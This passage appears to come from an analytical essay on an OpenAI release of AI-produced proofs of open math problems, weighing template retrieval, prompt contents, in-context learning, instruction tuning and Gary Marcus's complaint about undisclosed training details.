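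A model that only retrieved templates would be unlikely to have produced that. Other proofs in the release stay closer to known methods. Leech and colleagues report that a 199-page proof about the Riemann zeta function presents its main contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible. Mathematicians often make progress this way, and doing so still requires seeing that the two methods can be combined.

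### Instructions, examples and the rest of the training

OpenAI says that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to a statement reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). If so, users probably didn't coach the model through the proofs. The prompts could still have contained demonstrations, because one prompt can hold many solved examples. Leech and colleagues found that OpenAI had published the prompts for only ten results.

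Even without demonstrations, the model had to use the information in its prompt, including any definitions given with the problem, which is also in-context learning in the broad sense that Lampinen and colleagues prefer. Instruction tuning, or some training with the same effect, probably helped get the model to attempt a proof at all, though that is far from giving it the ability to finish one. A base model might have continued the statement of an open problem with a list of related problems, much as it might follow the kite problem with another exercise.

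Marcus (2026), in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, complains that OpenAI disclosed nothing about the model's architecture, training data or post-training. He also says the failure rate is unknown, which is too strong given the figure of about 4,000 problems. His complaint about training is harder to answer, because the success could come from reinforcement learning on proofs that Lean can check or from more general reasoning ability. In the first case, it might not extend to subjects without such a checker. Distinguishing the two explanations would require results from the same model at different stages of training, which OpenAI did not include in the release.
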